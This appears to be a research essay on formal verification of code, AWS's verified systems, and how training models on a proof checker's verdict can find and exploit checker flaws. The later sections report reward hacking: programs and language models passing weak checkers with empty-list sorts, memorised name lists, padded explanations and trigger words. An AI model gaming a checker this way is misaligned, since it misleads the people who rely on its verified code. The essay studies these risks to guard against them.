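# Verified code whose author is trained to pass the checker: what the AWS record leaves out

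## What a proof checker establishes and what must be trusted

Formal verification means proving, in a formal logic, that a program does what a written statement requires. A proof covers every input the statement mentions, whereas a test runs the program on only a few. Engineers have verified an operating-system core, a C compiler and a cryptographic library this way, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) used formal verification to rebuild its authorization engine. The people behind those proofs wanted the code to be right. AI systems now write both code and proofs, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes coding agents that already produce code faster than people can review it. Whoever receives the code has to decide whether to use it based largely on whether a proof checker, which is itself a program, accepts the proof.

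### A sorting routine and its proof

Take a routine that sorts a list of whole numbers. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook, develops one in Rocq, a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking proofs) formerly named Coq. In plain notation:

```
code            sort(empty list)     = empty list
                sort(h, then rest)   = insert h into sort(rest)

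specification   for every list L:
                (1) sort(L) is in order
                (2) sort(L) holds the same elements as L
```

Here "insert" puts h in front of the first number in the list that is at least as large as h. The specification is the formal statement of what the code must do. "The same elements" includes repeats, so a list with two fives has to come back with two fives.

The proof goes by induction on the length of the list. The empty list is in order and has lost nothing. Suppose the routine handles "rest" correctly. Inserting one number at its proper place in an ordered list leaves the list ordered, and it adds that number and nothing else. So both clauses hold for a list one element longer, and therefore for lists of every length. A human reader would accept this argument as written, but a proof checker needs every step spelled out so that it can confirm that each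 one follows from earlier steps by a rule of the logic.

Without clause 2, a routine that discards its input and always returns the empty list meets the specification, because an empty list counts as being in order. The proof takes one step and is correct. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) defines a specification as weak if two implementations can both satisfy it but return different outputs for the same valid input. Clause 1 alone is weak by this definition. The two clauses together allow exactly one output for a list of numbers, but they are weak for customer records sorted by age, because two customers of the same age may come out in either order. Neither clause limits running time. The 2020 edition of *Insertion Sort* warns students that Coq will check a proof against a specification but "you can't prove that you have the right specification."

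The specification has to come from whoever will rely on the code, since the checker cannot detect a missing clause. The code and the proof can come from anybody, even an enemy, which is much of the method's appeal. The checker has to come from a third party, and the author of the proof must have no means of altering it. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026), a set of slides by Leonardo de Moura, chief architect of the proof assistant Lean, gives a small example of this arrangement. In a file, one party names a number, leaves its value blank and states that it exceeds 37. The other party fills in 38 and a one-line proof, though a million would also have passed.

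### Two families of checker

The proof assistants Lean, Rocq and Isabelle each rely on a kernel, a small program that checks every completed proof. The author can find the proof by any method, including heavy automation or a language model, and the method doesn't have to be reliable because the kernel checks only the resulting steps.

In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) compares the two ways to build such a kernel. Rocq keeps the whole low-level proof, so a sceptic can write a separate small program to recheck it, but storing the proof uses memory. Robin Milner ran into this problem in 1972, on a machine with little more than a megabyte that dozens of researchers shared, and his next system discarded the steps and kept only the theorems. In that design, which Isabelle follows, "theorem" is a protected data type, and only the kernel's axioms and inference rules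 can create a value of that type. The sceptic has no stored proof to recheck and must trust the kernel itself. Either way, the kernel can be very small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) reports a system in which the checker, the logic and the definition of safety together took under 2,700 lines of code.

Dafny and Verus belong to the other family, the solver-based verifiers. The author writes code with a specification and some hints alongside it, and the tool looks for the proof. For the sorting routine, the tool builds formulas that amount to "there is a list for which the output is out of order or holds different elements from the input". It passes them to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If the solver reports "unsatisfiable" for every formula, no such list exists and the verifier accepts the code.

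That verdict depends on two large pieces of software, the solver and the translator that produces its input. Philipp points out that a "satisfiable" answer from the solver comes with values that anyone can plug in and check, while a bare "unsatisfiable" leaves nothing to inspect. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) describes how a Dafny program is translated into an intermediate language, Boogie, and then into logical formulas, which go to a solver such as Z3. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)* (2021) describes Boogie's part as a series of program-to-program translations that ends in a formula. A mistake in any of these steps can give the solver the wrong formula, so that its answer is correct but the "verified" claim is false. Philipp knows of three bugs in the version of Verus he used that had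 this effect.

The families can also be combined. Philipp had AI agents extend Z3 to output a certificate for each "unsatisfiable" answer, and had them build small verified checkers for those certificates. All 3,726 solver queries from 20 Verus packages passed. This is encouraging, though the packages were the project's own and the certificate format was built around them. Philipp still listed the first stages of Verus's translation among the things that must be trusted.

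### What an accepted proof leaves to trust

An accepted proof shows that the code meets its specification, provided the trusted base is correct. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for that conclusion to follow from the checker's acceptance.

| What must be right | Kernel (Lean, Rocq, Isabelle) | Solver-based verifier (Dafny, Verus) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The theorem statement and every definition it uses | The conditions on inputs and outputs, and every definition they use |
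| Unproved statements | Every axiom the proof depends on | Every assumption in the code and its libraries |
| Checker | A consistent logic and the kernel's code | The translation into formulas and the solver |
| Route to a running program | Code generator or compiler | Translator to a target language, then that language's compiler |
| Machine | Hardware, operating system, any unverified low-level code | The same |
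| Handling | The parser, the display of the verdict, the machine that builds the proof | The same |

An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Every logic has some, and Lean's standard three are harmless, but an author can declare more. An escape hatch is a documented feature that lets an author skip a proof obligation. For example, an assume statement makes the verifier take a claim as given. Honest programmers constantly use escape hatches to put off hard steps. A soundness bug is a defect that makes a checker accept a proof of something false.

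Verification tools do have soundness bugs. Nezamabadi and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found them in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler, and that nobody had proved either correct. The compiler matters because the proof is about the source text; *Baking for Dafny* (2025) lists both the translator to the target language and that language's own tools as trusted. On the solver side, *Once4All* (2025) describes a fuzzing campaign (feeding a program masses of generated inputs to provoke failures) that found four soundness bugs in Z3 and another solver, cvc5. Three of the Z3 bugs from that campaign, not necessarily soundness bugs, had been present for more than six years. The developers of Lean, which competes with Dafny, call Dafny's trusted base "vast".

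Opinions differ on how much bugs in verification tools matter in practice, even among people who hunt for them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) sees a strong case for treating these tools as critical software, but admits in a footnote to not being "fully sold" on how dangerous their bugs are. *What the Proofs Assume*, which covers the verified operating-system core seL4, also treats prover bugs as a lesser concern. It lists about 340 lines of hand-written assembly for one type of processor, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware, and devices that write to memory directly. It also lists the assumptions that the logic is consistent and that the prover checked this proof correctly, but suggests that readers who worry should worry about the first group.

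That ranking makes sense for seL4, whose developers were trying to get it right. But if someone does reach a flaw in the logic or the prover, there is no natural limit to what they can prove with it. Suppose a checker has accepted the statement 0 = 1 because of a bad axiom, a misused escape hatch or a soundness bug, and let Q be any claim.

1. Since 0 = 1 holds, "0 = 1 or Q" holds.
2. Ordinary arithmetic proves that 0 ≠ 1, so Q must hold.

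If Q is "this routine meets both clauses", then the routine that returns an empty list can be proved to meet them, even if the original flaw has nothing to do with sorting. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a set of course notes, points out that an inconsistent set of axioms proves too much, however elegant the software around it. A weak specification is a different problem, because the theorem is true and a better kernel would still accept it.

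### Three kinds of author

The AI systems discussed here are trained on the checker's verdicts. A language model receives a specification and writes code together with a proof that the code meets it. The checker accepts or rejects the attempt, and the training software converts that verdict into a number called a verifier reward, say 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like those that scored 1 more likely, and the cycle repeats. The reward doesn't record why the checker accepted an attempt, so a routine that returns an empty list, with a proof that rests on an assumption nobody filtered out, gets the same score as a real sort with a real proof.

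An honest author may forget a case or misstate a lemma, but her mistakes have no particular tendency to occur where the checker is weak. A false theorem of hers gets through only if the mistake coincides with a soundness bug, which is unlikely. This is probably why the doubts about the danger of such bugs sound reasonable.

The deceiver wants a false claim to pass, so he looks for a flaw and hides that he used it. Paulson imagines a contractor, paid to deliver a verified operating system, who cuts corners and conceals it, perhaps by tampering with how formulas appear on the screen. In 2022 Paulson thought that designing proof assistants against such a person "smacks of paranoia". Such a contractor has a reputation to lose and a contract that someone can enforce.

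The selected author is whatever survives a process that keeps what passes, and it need not have goals. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by varying their code and favouring the variants that pass more tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg settled on a version that always returned an empty list. Evolution lacks foresight and intentionality, as the paper notes, so nothing was trying to deceive the researchers. The process rewarded passing the tests, and the tests were missing a clause. This example used tests, so it is not evidence about how proof checkers hold up, but clause 2 closes exactly the gap those tests left.

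A language model is a more complicated case than GenProg, because it can read a checker's documentation and may form something like a plan. Whoever receives its work usually cannot tell which of the three authors produced it. Philipp concedes that his data do not separate honest error from gaming, and he designs for an agent that behaves like an adversary rewarded for passing, whatever is going on inside it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, divides proof attempts into honest and malicious, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. That may be unfair as a description of the model's psychology, but it errs on the safe side as a rule for deciding how much to check.

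De Moura writes on one of his slides that "reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut," but the slide offers no evidence. Whether trained models will get past a kernel as good as Lean's is still an open question. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents trained to get through a formal-methods gate will learn to hack it, and announces a wager on the subject. Someone with machine-written code and an accepted proof needs to know, before that question is settled, which checks are enough for an honest author but not for one trained to pass the checker.

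## Whom and what the AWS proofs guarded against

AWS rents computing power and storage to other businesses, whose data then sits on machines they never see. Byron Cook founded the company's Automated Reasoning Group in 2015, and AWS engineers have since written about what they proved and what they had to assume. Five of their projects show which checks seemed sufficient when colleagues wrote the code. These projects covered boot code, cryptographic libraries, the Cedar policy language, the engine that decides permissions across AWS, and a component that isolates customers' virtual machines from one another.

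### Boot code and cryptography

Boot code is the first software to run when a computer starts. AWS's boot code is written in C, a language with no built-in protection against writing to the wrong part of memory. In the AWS security blog interview *Daniel Schwartz-Narbonne shares how automated reasoning is helping achieve the provable security*, Schwartz-Narbonne describes how he, two colleagues from the reasoning group and some infrastructure engineers proved that the code is memory safe, meaning that it writes only to memory it is allowed to use. They used a model checker, a program that examines every path through the code from every possible input. It turns each line into an equation about the state of the machine and uses a solver to look for a state in which something has gone wrong.

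The adversary in the interview sends a message longer than the space reserved for it, so that the surplus overwrites trusted data. The proof rules this out for every boot configuration, device configuration and boot source, and for every program that the boot code might load next. Attached hardware can also change memory while the code runs, so the team modeled everything the hardware could do and validated the model with the product teams who knew the machines. The trusted base includes that model, the model checker and the checker's solver. Schwartz-Narbonne describes no separate test of the checker or the solver. Memory safety is also a narrow property, since a boot program that halted immediately would have it too.

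AWS went further with its cryptography. Chapman, Petcher and colleagues (2024) say in *Formal Verification of Cryptographic Software at AWS* that for the most common algorithms the company aims for full functional correctness, which means that the code computes exactly what a formal specification requires. AWS-LC, the general library, began as a copy of Google's BoringSSL, so AWS inherited C and assembly code from outsiders and proved it correct afterwards. For s2n-tls, which implements the protocol that secures web connections, AWS developed the code and the proofs together. AWS also proved that the running time of s2n-tls doesn't depend on secret values. That proof matters only against someone who times the responses to work out a key, so the adversary is again outside the code.

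A third library, s2n-bignum, does arithmetic on the very large numbers that encryption needs. NWQuantum's *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes one addition to it, a fast encryption routine in assembly language so intricate that manual review could not guarantee it was right. A single AWS team contributed the routine, its specification and its proof. They checked the proof with HOL Light, a proof assistant that team member John Harrison had developed. When code comes from a stranger, the safe arrangement is for the recipient to write the specification and a third party to supply the checker. Here one group supplied all four pieces, but AWS had little reason to object because the team worked for the company that would run the code. Outsiders can also rerun the proofs from scratch, using the library's public repository.

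Chapman and his co-authors imagine a sceptic asking "why should I trust your proof tool?" and concede that it is a good point. They answer that vendors should publish an assurance case for each tool, as some already do for software in aircraft and railways. They leave open how to present and challenge the assumptions behind a proof.

### Cedar's two implementations

An application that uses Cedar hands over its decisions about access. Someone asks to open a document, the application passes the request to Cedar, and Cedar consults policies that say who may do what. Some policies permit and others forbid, and the decision follows one rule:

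```
allow the request   if   at least one permit policy applies
                    and  no forbid policy applies
deny it             otherwise
```

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team, mostly AWS staff, wrote the system twice. One version is a 1,673-line model in Lean, which is meant for people to read and serves as the specification. The other is the production code in Rust, which has 15,693 lines for the main components and includes the optimizations and error messages that users need. The team proves theorems about the model and then tests whether the Rust code behaves like it, but no proof covers the Rust code itself.

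The team considered two ways to avoid this gap. One was to write everything in Lean and deploy the C code that Lean generates, but few programmers know Lean, the generated C is hard to debug, and an error in Lean's compiler could open a security hole. The other was to verify the Rust code directly with Verus or a similar tool, but in 2024 the team judged that such tools could not handle enough of Rust's standard library.

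The theorems about the model cover properties a security engineer would ask for. A request fails if any forbid policy applies to it, even if another policy permits it. It also fails if no policy permits it. The order of the policies doesn't affect the result. The validator checks policies before anyone uses them, and the hardest theorem is that evaluating a policy it accepts never causes a type error, such as comparing two users with "less than". The model of the validator is 532 lines long, and the proofs about it are 4,686 lines. While working on these proofs, the team found four bugs. They found one, which could make the validator run forever, because Lean requires a proof that every recursive function terminates.

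The link between model and production code is differential testing: run two implementations on the same inputs and look for disagreement. A test goes like this:

1. A generator invents a schema, which lists the kinds of user, document and action in an imaginary application.
2. It fills the schema with data, such as particular users, the groups they belong to and the documents they own.
3. It writes policies and requests that refer to those users and documents.
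4. The Lean model and the Rust code each decide the requests.
5. If the answers differ, at least one of the two is wrong and an engineer investigates.

Steps 1 to 3 have to build on one another, because a policy and a request generated independently would mostly mention users and attributes that don't exist, and the tests would exercise little except the error handling. Even with this precaution, 35.5% of the conditions that one generator produced were just "true" or "false", which tests almost nothing. The team added another generator and reduced the share to 9.7%.

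In 2024 each kind of test ran for six hours a day and covered millions of inputs. Pant (2026), an AWS speaker, puts the volume at about 100 million tests a night in the talk *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*. According to a case study by the developers of Lean, the model takes 5 microseconds per test and the Rust code 7, so 100 million tests take only about 20 minutes of processor time, not counting the time to generate the inputs.

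Testing had found 21 bugs by the time of the 2024 paper. Ten were disagreements between the Lean model and the Rust code, and the rest came from checks on the Rust code alone, such as whether printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy. In one disagreement, the two versions measured the length of a piece of text in different units, and the team dropped the feature because it would have confused users as well. In another, the Lean model wrongly rejected a valid internet address. That error was in the specification, so no proof would have revealed it. A second implementation can expose such a mistake if it doesn't contain the same one.

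Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. The Rust code had a bug in the "in" operation, which decides whether a user belongs to a group, and the generators never produced an input that revealed it. The parser also accepted some policies with faulty syntax, which the tests missed because the generators can only produce policies with correct syntax.

If the two versions disagree on a fraction *p* of the generator's inputs, and the inputs are independent, then they agree on all *N* tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly e^(−*pN*). For a night of 100 million tests, that probability falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3 in 100 million. So after a night with no disagreements, an engineer can be fairly confident that disagreements are rarer than that among the inputs this generator tends to produce. Independence is only an approximation, because the real generator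 steers towards code it hasn't reached yet. This doesn't rule out a disagreement that depends on one exact name or number. Honest programmers do make such mistakes, as the nine missed bugs confirm, but they have no reason to prefer them.

AWS says it chose Lean partly for its small trusted base, and the slide deck *Lean* notes that Cedar's developers had begun with Dafny. The Lean case study claims that developers need to trust only Lean's kernel, not the whole toolchain. That is fair for the theorems about the model, but the handling of a customer's request also depends on the Rust compiler, a 4,114-line parser that has no model, and production code that is checked against the model by testing. Disselkoen and colleagues don't describe an adversary, but the theorems seem to guard against a user who asks for something the policies don't allow.

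Inside AWS, a different engine decides permissions, handling more than 1.2 billion requests per second. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* describes how a team rewrote it in Dafny and compiled the result to Java. The Java had to be readable, partly so that the engineers who would maintain it would trust it. Before deployment, the team compared the old and new engines on 10^15 production samples, nearly ten days of requests at that rate, to confirm that the specification matched the old engine's behaviour. The comparison would probably also have exposed any translation error that changed a common decision, which is useful because much of Dafny's machinery had not been proved correct.

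### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS runs many customers' virtual machines (simulated computers) on each physical server, and a program called a hypervisor controls them. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small component of that hypervisor, written in Rust, and is the only part that can access customers' data. The rest of the hypervisor creates and schedules virtual machines but must send the engine a request for any operation on their contents, and the engine checks each request. Saidi says in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine's purpose is to isolate customers' machines from each other and from AWS's own operators. The design also protects customers if the rest of the hypervisor misbehaves, so AWS is also guarding against code that its own engineers wrote.

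The model and proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, run to 330,000 lines, according to both Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* and a 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues. The total was 260,000 in December 2025, when Mulligan (2025) announced the work to other researchers in *Nitro Isolation Engine*. Much of the total is specification rather than proof, according to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, which describes a version of about a quarter of a million lines. The specifications cover the processor, the Rust operations and what they should do, and the security properties, and all of them have to be right for the theorem to mean what AWS says it means.

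One group of theorems establishes that the code does what its specification requires, always finishes, and never crashes or accesses memory outside its own. Another establishes that no operation on one customer's machine alters the private state of another customer's. The confidentiality theorem concerns two servers that are identical except for a secret inside customer A's machine. If customer B can't tell the servers apart before the engine takes a step, B still can't tell them apart afterward. The proof would fail if anything the engine did that was visible to B depended on A's secret, except where the design allows information to leave.

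According to Saidi, the proofs assume, among other things, that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. The proofs also don't yet cover the whole engine. Chong and colleagues write that the system behaves as specified "for all operations", but they report that the proofs currently cover the core operations for managing virtual machines and only part of the handling of certain faults, with device management still to come. AWS therefore also relies on testing for the code that separates customers today. Engineers test general properties of the Rust code on generated inputs and run Kani, a model checker for Rust. They also turned the Isabelle specifications into runnable programs and used those to test conformance. For the locks that coordinate simultaneous operations, they used other tools, including Verus, which adds its translator and solver to the trusted base for that part.

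### Proofs that run again after every change

A proof covers one version of the source code, and AWS changes its code all the time. Suppose a programmer speeds up the sorting routine from the previous section by skipping any number that is already in the list. The output is still in order, and a test suite without repeated numbers still passes. But one step in the old proof shows that "insert" adds the new number and otherwise leaves the list's contents unchanged. The checker can't confirm that step for the new code, so it rejects the proof and points to the place where it failed. This catches the bug even if nobody thought to test a list with repeated numbers. If the checker accepts the proof after a change, the original guarantee covers the new code for every input.

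Software teams commonly use continuous integration, in which a server rebuilds and tests the program whenever someone submits a change. AWS adds its proofs to that routine; for example, every change to the boot code triggers the model checker. In AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, Cook writes that engineers reran the proofs after every change to the internal authorization engine, which gave them the confidence to make it 50% faster than its predecessor. FM@Scale's *Formal Methods at Scale* (2019), the organizers' notes on a talk by Cook, calls this kind of integration "the most valuable aspect of formal verification over time".

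It is practical because checking a finished proof is quick even when writing it took years. Cedar's proofs take about three minutes to check, and the quarter-million-line version of the Nitro proof took half an hour on an ordinary laptop. Repairing proofs takes more work, and even a correct change can break one. The notes on Cook's talk list semi-automated repair among the problems he wanted solved.

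Changing Cedar's Rust code does not change the Lean proofs, so rerunning them cannot detect a regression in that code. The differential tests have to catch it. The team keeps a compact set of inputs from earlier runs and tests each change on them without waiting for the nightly run. AWS releases a version of Cedar only if the model, the proofs and the differential tests are all up to date.

All of this catches regressions only while the specification stays the same. If the programmer who skips repeated numbers also deletes the clause about keeping the same elements, the rerun succeeds. An honest programmer would delete that clause only if the requirement had changed, and would expect a colleague to ask about it.

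### Looking for an author who gains from a false pass

This section tests the claim that none of these projects planned for someone who writes code or proofs and benefits when the checker accepts something false. The adversaries they name are a sender of malformed messages, an eavesdropper who measures timing, a user without permission, a neighbouring virtual machine, an AWS operator and the rest of the hypervisor. All of them attack software that is already running. The stated assumptions concern things that might be wrong by accident. Cook mentions compilers and processors, Saidi the Rust compiler and hardware, and Mulligan the accuracy of the model. None of these lists includes the good faith of whoever wrote the proof, even as an assumption.

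Cook's doubts about solvers come closest to considering an author who exploits the checker. The notes on his 2019 talk list "Proving the soundness of the SMT solvers" among his team's open problems, in the same entry as keeping track of what each proof assumes about its environment. By then AWS relied heavily on the solvers, including to analyze customers' access rules and virtual networks. So the head of the group said publicly that a key part of the trusted base was unproven. The one-line entry gives no reason for the concern, and nothing in it suggests that anyone might look for an unsound solver result on purpose. The entries on either side are about threat models from security reviews and maintaining proofs as code changes.

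AWS plainly worries about insiders, but the controls it describes limit what an operator can do to a live system. AWS states that no person can log in to the servers that run customers' machines or read their memory, and that no employee can deploy code directly onto them. It had NCC Group, an outside security firm, examine its assurances. The ban on direct deployment comes closer to the case at issue, because it presumably forces a dishonest programmer's work through some process that other people can see. It would still do nothing about a misleading proof that had gone through that process. A control on the proof itself, such as a rule that its author may not alter the specification, would be evidence against the claim if it was adopted because the author might cheat.

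Customers also write code, in the form of policies, and some customers are hostile. The proofs about Cedar's model cover their policies because the theorems hold for every policy anyone could write. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* similarly claims that another part of Nitro, the code that parses control messages, has no memory errors whatever configuration file or network input it receives. In both cases the hostile party supplies an input but does not help write the proof.

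Cedar's policy analysis is the best candidate for a counterexample in the record. It can translate two sets of policies into formulas and use a solver to look for a request that one set allows and the other doesn't. If there is none, the two sets are equivalent. An employee at a customer's firm who wants wider access might have to show a reviewer that his edit changes nothing. He wrote the text under analysis and would gain from a false "equivalent" result. Disselkoen and colleagues, however, present the analysis as a way for users to understand their own policies and don't discuss anyone trying to fool it. The employee would also need a flaw in the translation or the solver, because the policy language is small and he can't add axioms or assume statements.

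AWS, too, could gain from a false pass. Chapman and colleagues hope that regulators will accept proofs as evidence and so certify cryptographic software faster, which would help the company that submits them. They propose handing over the code, proofs and tools so that the recipient can reproduce the whole case. AWS also plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs of the Nitro Isolation Engine. Both steps would help against a dishonest vendor, but the stated reasons for them are openness and faster certification. The sceptic in the 2024 paper doubts the tool rather than the people who used it.

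So the claim holds for these published accounts, though the policy analysis comes close to being an exception. It is weaker for what AWS engineers have considered in private. AWS writes threat models during security reviews before launch, and in 2019 Cook listed connecting those models to formal properties as another unsolved problem. An internal review may well mention a malicious colleague. Saidi also refers readers to a white paper for Nitro's assumptions, and if any of them concerns a dishonest proof author, the claim is false for that project.

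If AWS did leave this threat out, it had good reasons. Very few people could have carried it out. According to the notes on Cook's talk, tools like Coq and Dafny were so hard to learn that only insiders with doctorates used them, and there were hardly any experts to hire. The Nitro abstract lists eleven people, including Lawrence Paulson, who in 2022 had thought it close to paranoid to design proof assistants against a dishonest contractor. His name is on the proof, and the field is small enough that most people who could find a trick in it would know him.

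Colleagues could also read the work. Cedar's model is short because the team wanted people to understand it, and Saidi says that the Nitro engine's minimal code is easier for people to audit. Such review makes sabotage harder, though it is not designed to catch a skilled saboteur.

An engineer would also have little to gain from getting a false theorem past the checker. Cedar's release rule gives her a reason to want the proof accepted, particularly near a deadline, but a false theorem about the validator would leave the bug in place for a customer to hit, and she or a colleague would have to fix it later under worse conditions. When Lean rejected the validator that could run forever, the team repaired the validator. They wanted one that worked, and the proof was useful to them only as a way to find out whether they had it.

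## How training on a checker's verdict finds its flaws

Training rewards a model only for getting its code accepted by the checker, and the model makes a huge number of attempts. As a result, exploiting a flaw that careful engineers would probably never encounter can become the main thing the model learns.

### Many attempts at a rare flaw

Suppose a checker has a flaw, and each attempt has a probability *q* of one in ten million of hitting it and getting a false claim accepted. All the figures in this calculation are invented. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts gets a false claim accepted is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

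| Author | Attempts | Chance of at least one false pass |
|---|---|---|
| A team of engineers | 2,000 | 0.02% |
| A training run | 100 million | 99.995% |

The two rows differ only in volume. The training run gets about ten false claims accepted without any intention to deceive, while the engineers will almost certainly never learn that the flaw exists. A better checker helps. If the flaw were a hundred times harder to hit, the same training run would have only a 9.5% chance of finding it.

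An engineer who found a flaw in the checker by accident would probably report it. If a model in training gets a false pass because of the flaw, it receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts it to produce more attempts like the one that passed.

### From a lucky pass to a habit

The exponential-weights update is a simple model of that adjustment. Each strategy has a weight, and every update multiplies the weight by exp(rate × reward), so strategies with higher rewards gain on the others. Take two strategies and, again, invented numbers. The exploit passes every time and earns 1. The honest strategy is to write a real proof, which succeeds one time in ten and so earns 0.1 on average. After *t* updates:

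```
odds of exploit to honest  =  starting odds × exp(rate × (1 − 0.1) × t)
```

With a rate of 1 and starting odds of one in ten million, the exploit spreads like this:

| Updates | Share of attempts that use the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.08% |
| 14 | 3% |
| 18 | 52% |
| 23 | 99% |

Someone who read a hundred attempts after ten updates would have a 92% chance of seeing no exploit, but eight updates later most attempts use it.

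The speed depends on the gap between the two rewards. If honest proofs succeeded nine times in ten, the odds would take about 161 updates to become even, so exploits spread fastest where honest proofs are hard to find. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, also favors exploits on such problems. The model makes several attempts at one problem, and the algorithm scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average. If 8 of 16 attempts pass, each of them scores 1. If only one passes, it scores 3.9. An exploit that passes where every honest attempt fails is therefore reinforced nearly four times as strongly as an attempt in a group where half pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

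The exponential-weights model leaves out several things that slow the exploit down in real training. It rewards the exploit at every update, even if no attempt has used it yet, whereas real training learns only from attempts the trained model has made. It keeps honest success at 10%, though training should raise that rate and narrow the gap with the exploit. Real algorithms also limit how far one update can move the trained model, and many penalize drifting from the starting point.

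Another omission can work in either direction. A language model doesn't store a separate weight for each strategy, so an update that favours one kind of answer changes the others too. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (the initials stand for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), analyze this case. They compare accepted wrong answers with accepted correct ones. Both earn 1, so the exponential-weights update would leave the odds between them unchanged. With shared parameters the odds can move:

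```
growth of log(wrong / correct)  =  p(1 − p) × (leakage + s × d²)
```

Here *p* is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, *s* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and *d* is the distance between the change to the model that makes wrong answers more likely and the change that makes correct ones more likely. Leakage is positive if moving the model from rejected answers towards correct ones also favours wrong answers over correct ones. When leakage is negative, it holds the exploit back. The term *s* × *d*² is never negative and grows with *s*, so an exploit that is already common tends to become more common. In a simulation, correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when 50% were wrong.

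### Training on imperfect checkers

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models puzzles that describe some trains and their cars and state which trains go east and which go west. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker runs the answer as a logic program and confirms that it gives every train the right direction. An answer that lists the eastbound trains by name also passes. Like "the output is in order" for a sorting routine, this specification leaves out a requirement, in this case that the rule must not depend on names. The researchers enforced this requirement with another checker, which renames all the trains and cars before it runs the answer. A general rule still passes, but a list fails because its names no longer match the trains.

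OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano took shortcuts, meaning answers that pass the usual checker but fail the renaming check, on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. The full GPT-5 took one on the same puzzles. GPT-5-mini took none at its lowest reasoning setting and more than 80 across 1,000 puzzles at its highest. Models trained without verifier reward, such as GPT-4o, never took any. These results suggest that training on verifier reward encourages shortcuts, but the models differ in many other ways, and Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its own. Two versions of the open model Olmo offer a closer comparison. Version 3, with 32 billion parameters, took no shortcuts, while version 3.1, which had the same setup but longer training on verifier reward, took 13.

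The team then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model identically except for the checker that supplied the reward, which had a maximum of 10 points. When the usual checker supplied the reward, the two checkers' scores rose together until about step 250. The usual checker's score then kept climbing while the renaming checker's levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. No gap opened when the renaming checker supplied the reward. This is good evidence that the choice of checker caused the shortcuts, though it comes from one pair of runs. The gap would not reveal an exploit that fooled both checkers.

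Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided that problem by choosing a task whose true score a program can compute. The task uses access policies that allow or block a request according to ten of its features. Those features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features settle each decision. The model has to explain a decision by naming the features responsible. The true score goes up when it names the right ones and down when it adds unnecessary ones. The team also built deliberately worse checkers, including one that checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, a test the model can always pass by naming nearly all of them.

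They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on that checker for 150 steps. By the end, the checker's score was 0.940, but the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one typical explanation from late in training, the model named eight features when only three mattered. Two runs that used the exact score as the reward raised it to 0.871 on average. When the team repeated the experiment with other software and another model, the exact score again ended below that of the comparison run in all ten cases, and in seven the difference was more than two standard errors. The loss was smaller, though, at between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original setting. The team tested several explanations for this, but none accounted for it, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

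Moya and colleagues showed how far training can spread an exploit that is already common in a model's answers. Their model had to replace the digits in a sequence by given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a correct ending and a wrong beginning. The researchers first taught the model a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then trained it on the verifier's verdict for 20 rounds. On new prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would discover an exploit through training, since the researchers taught it this one.

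Training can amplify an exploit that is rare at first. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a checker for decimal arithmetic, for example by making it accept any answer that contained a chosen word. Some runs collapsed even though the checker had accepted very few wrong answers at the start. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation program code followed by a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with a correct checker. Random errors mostly slowed training, because a model can't learn to cause them. Bugs in proof checkers are a greater risk because they usually produce the same wrong verdict each time the input is the same, so a model can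 learn to exploit them.

None of these experiments rewarded a proof. The train puzzles come closest, because their checker runs a logic program and returns an exact verdict. The access-policy study scores explanations, and the others compare numbers with an answer key. Trainers also use real proof checkers to supply rewards. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes using Lean to reward both whole proofs and individual steps.

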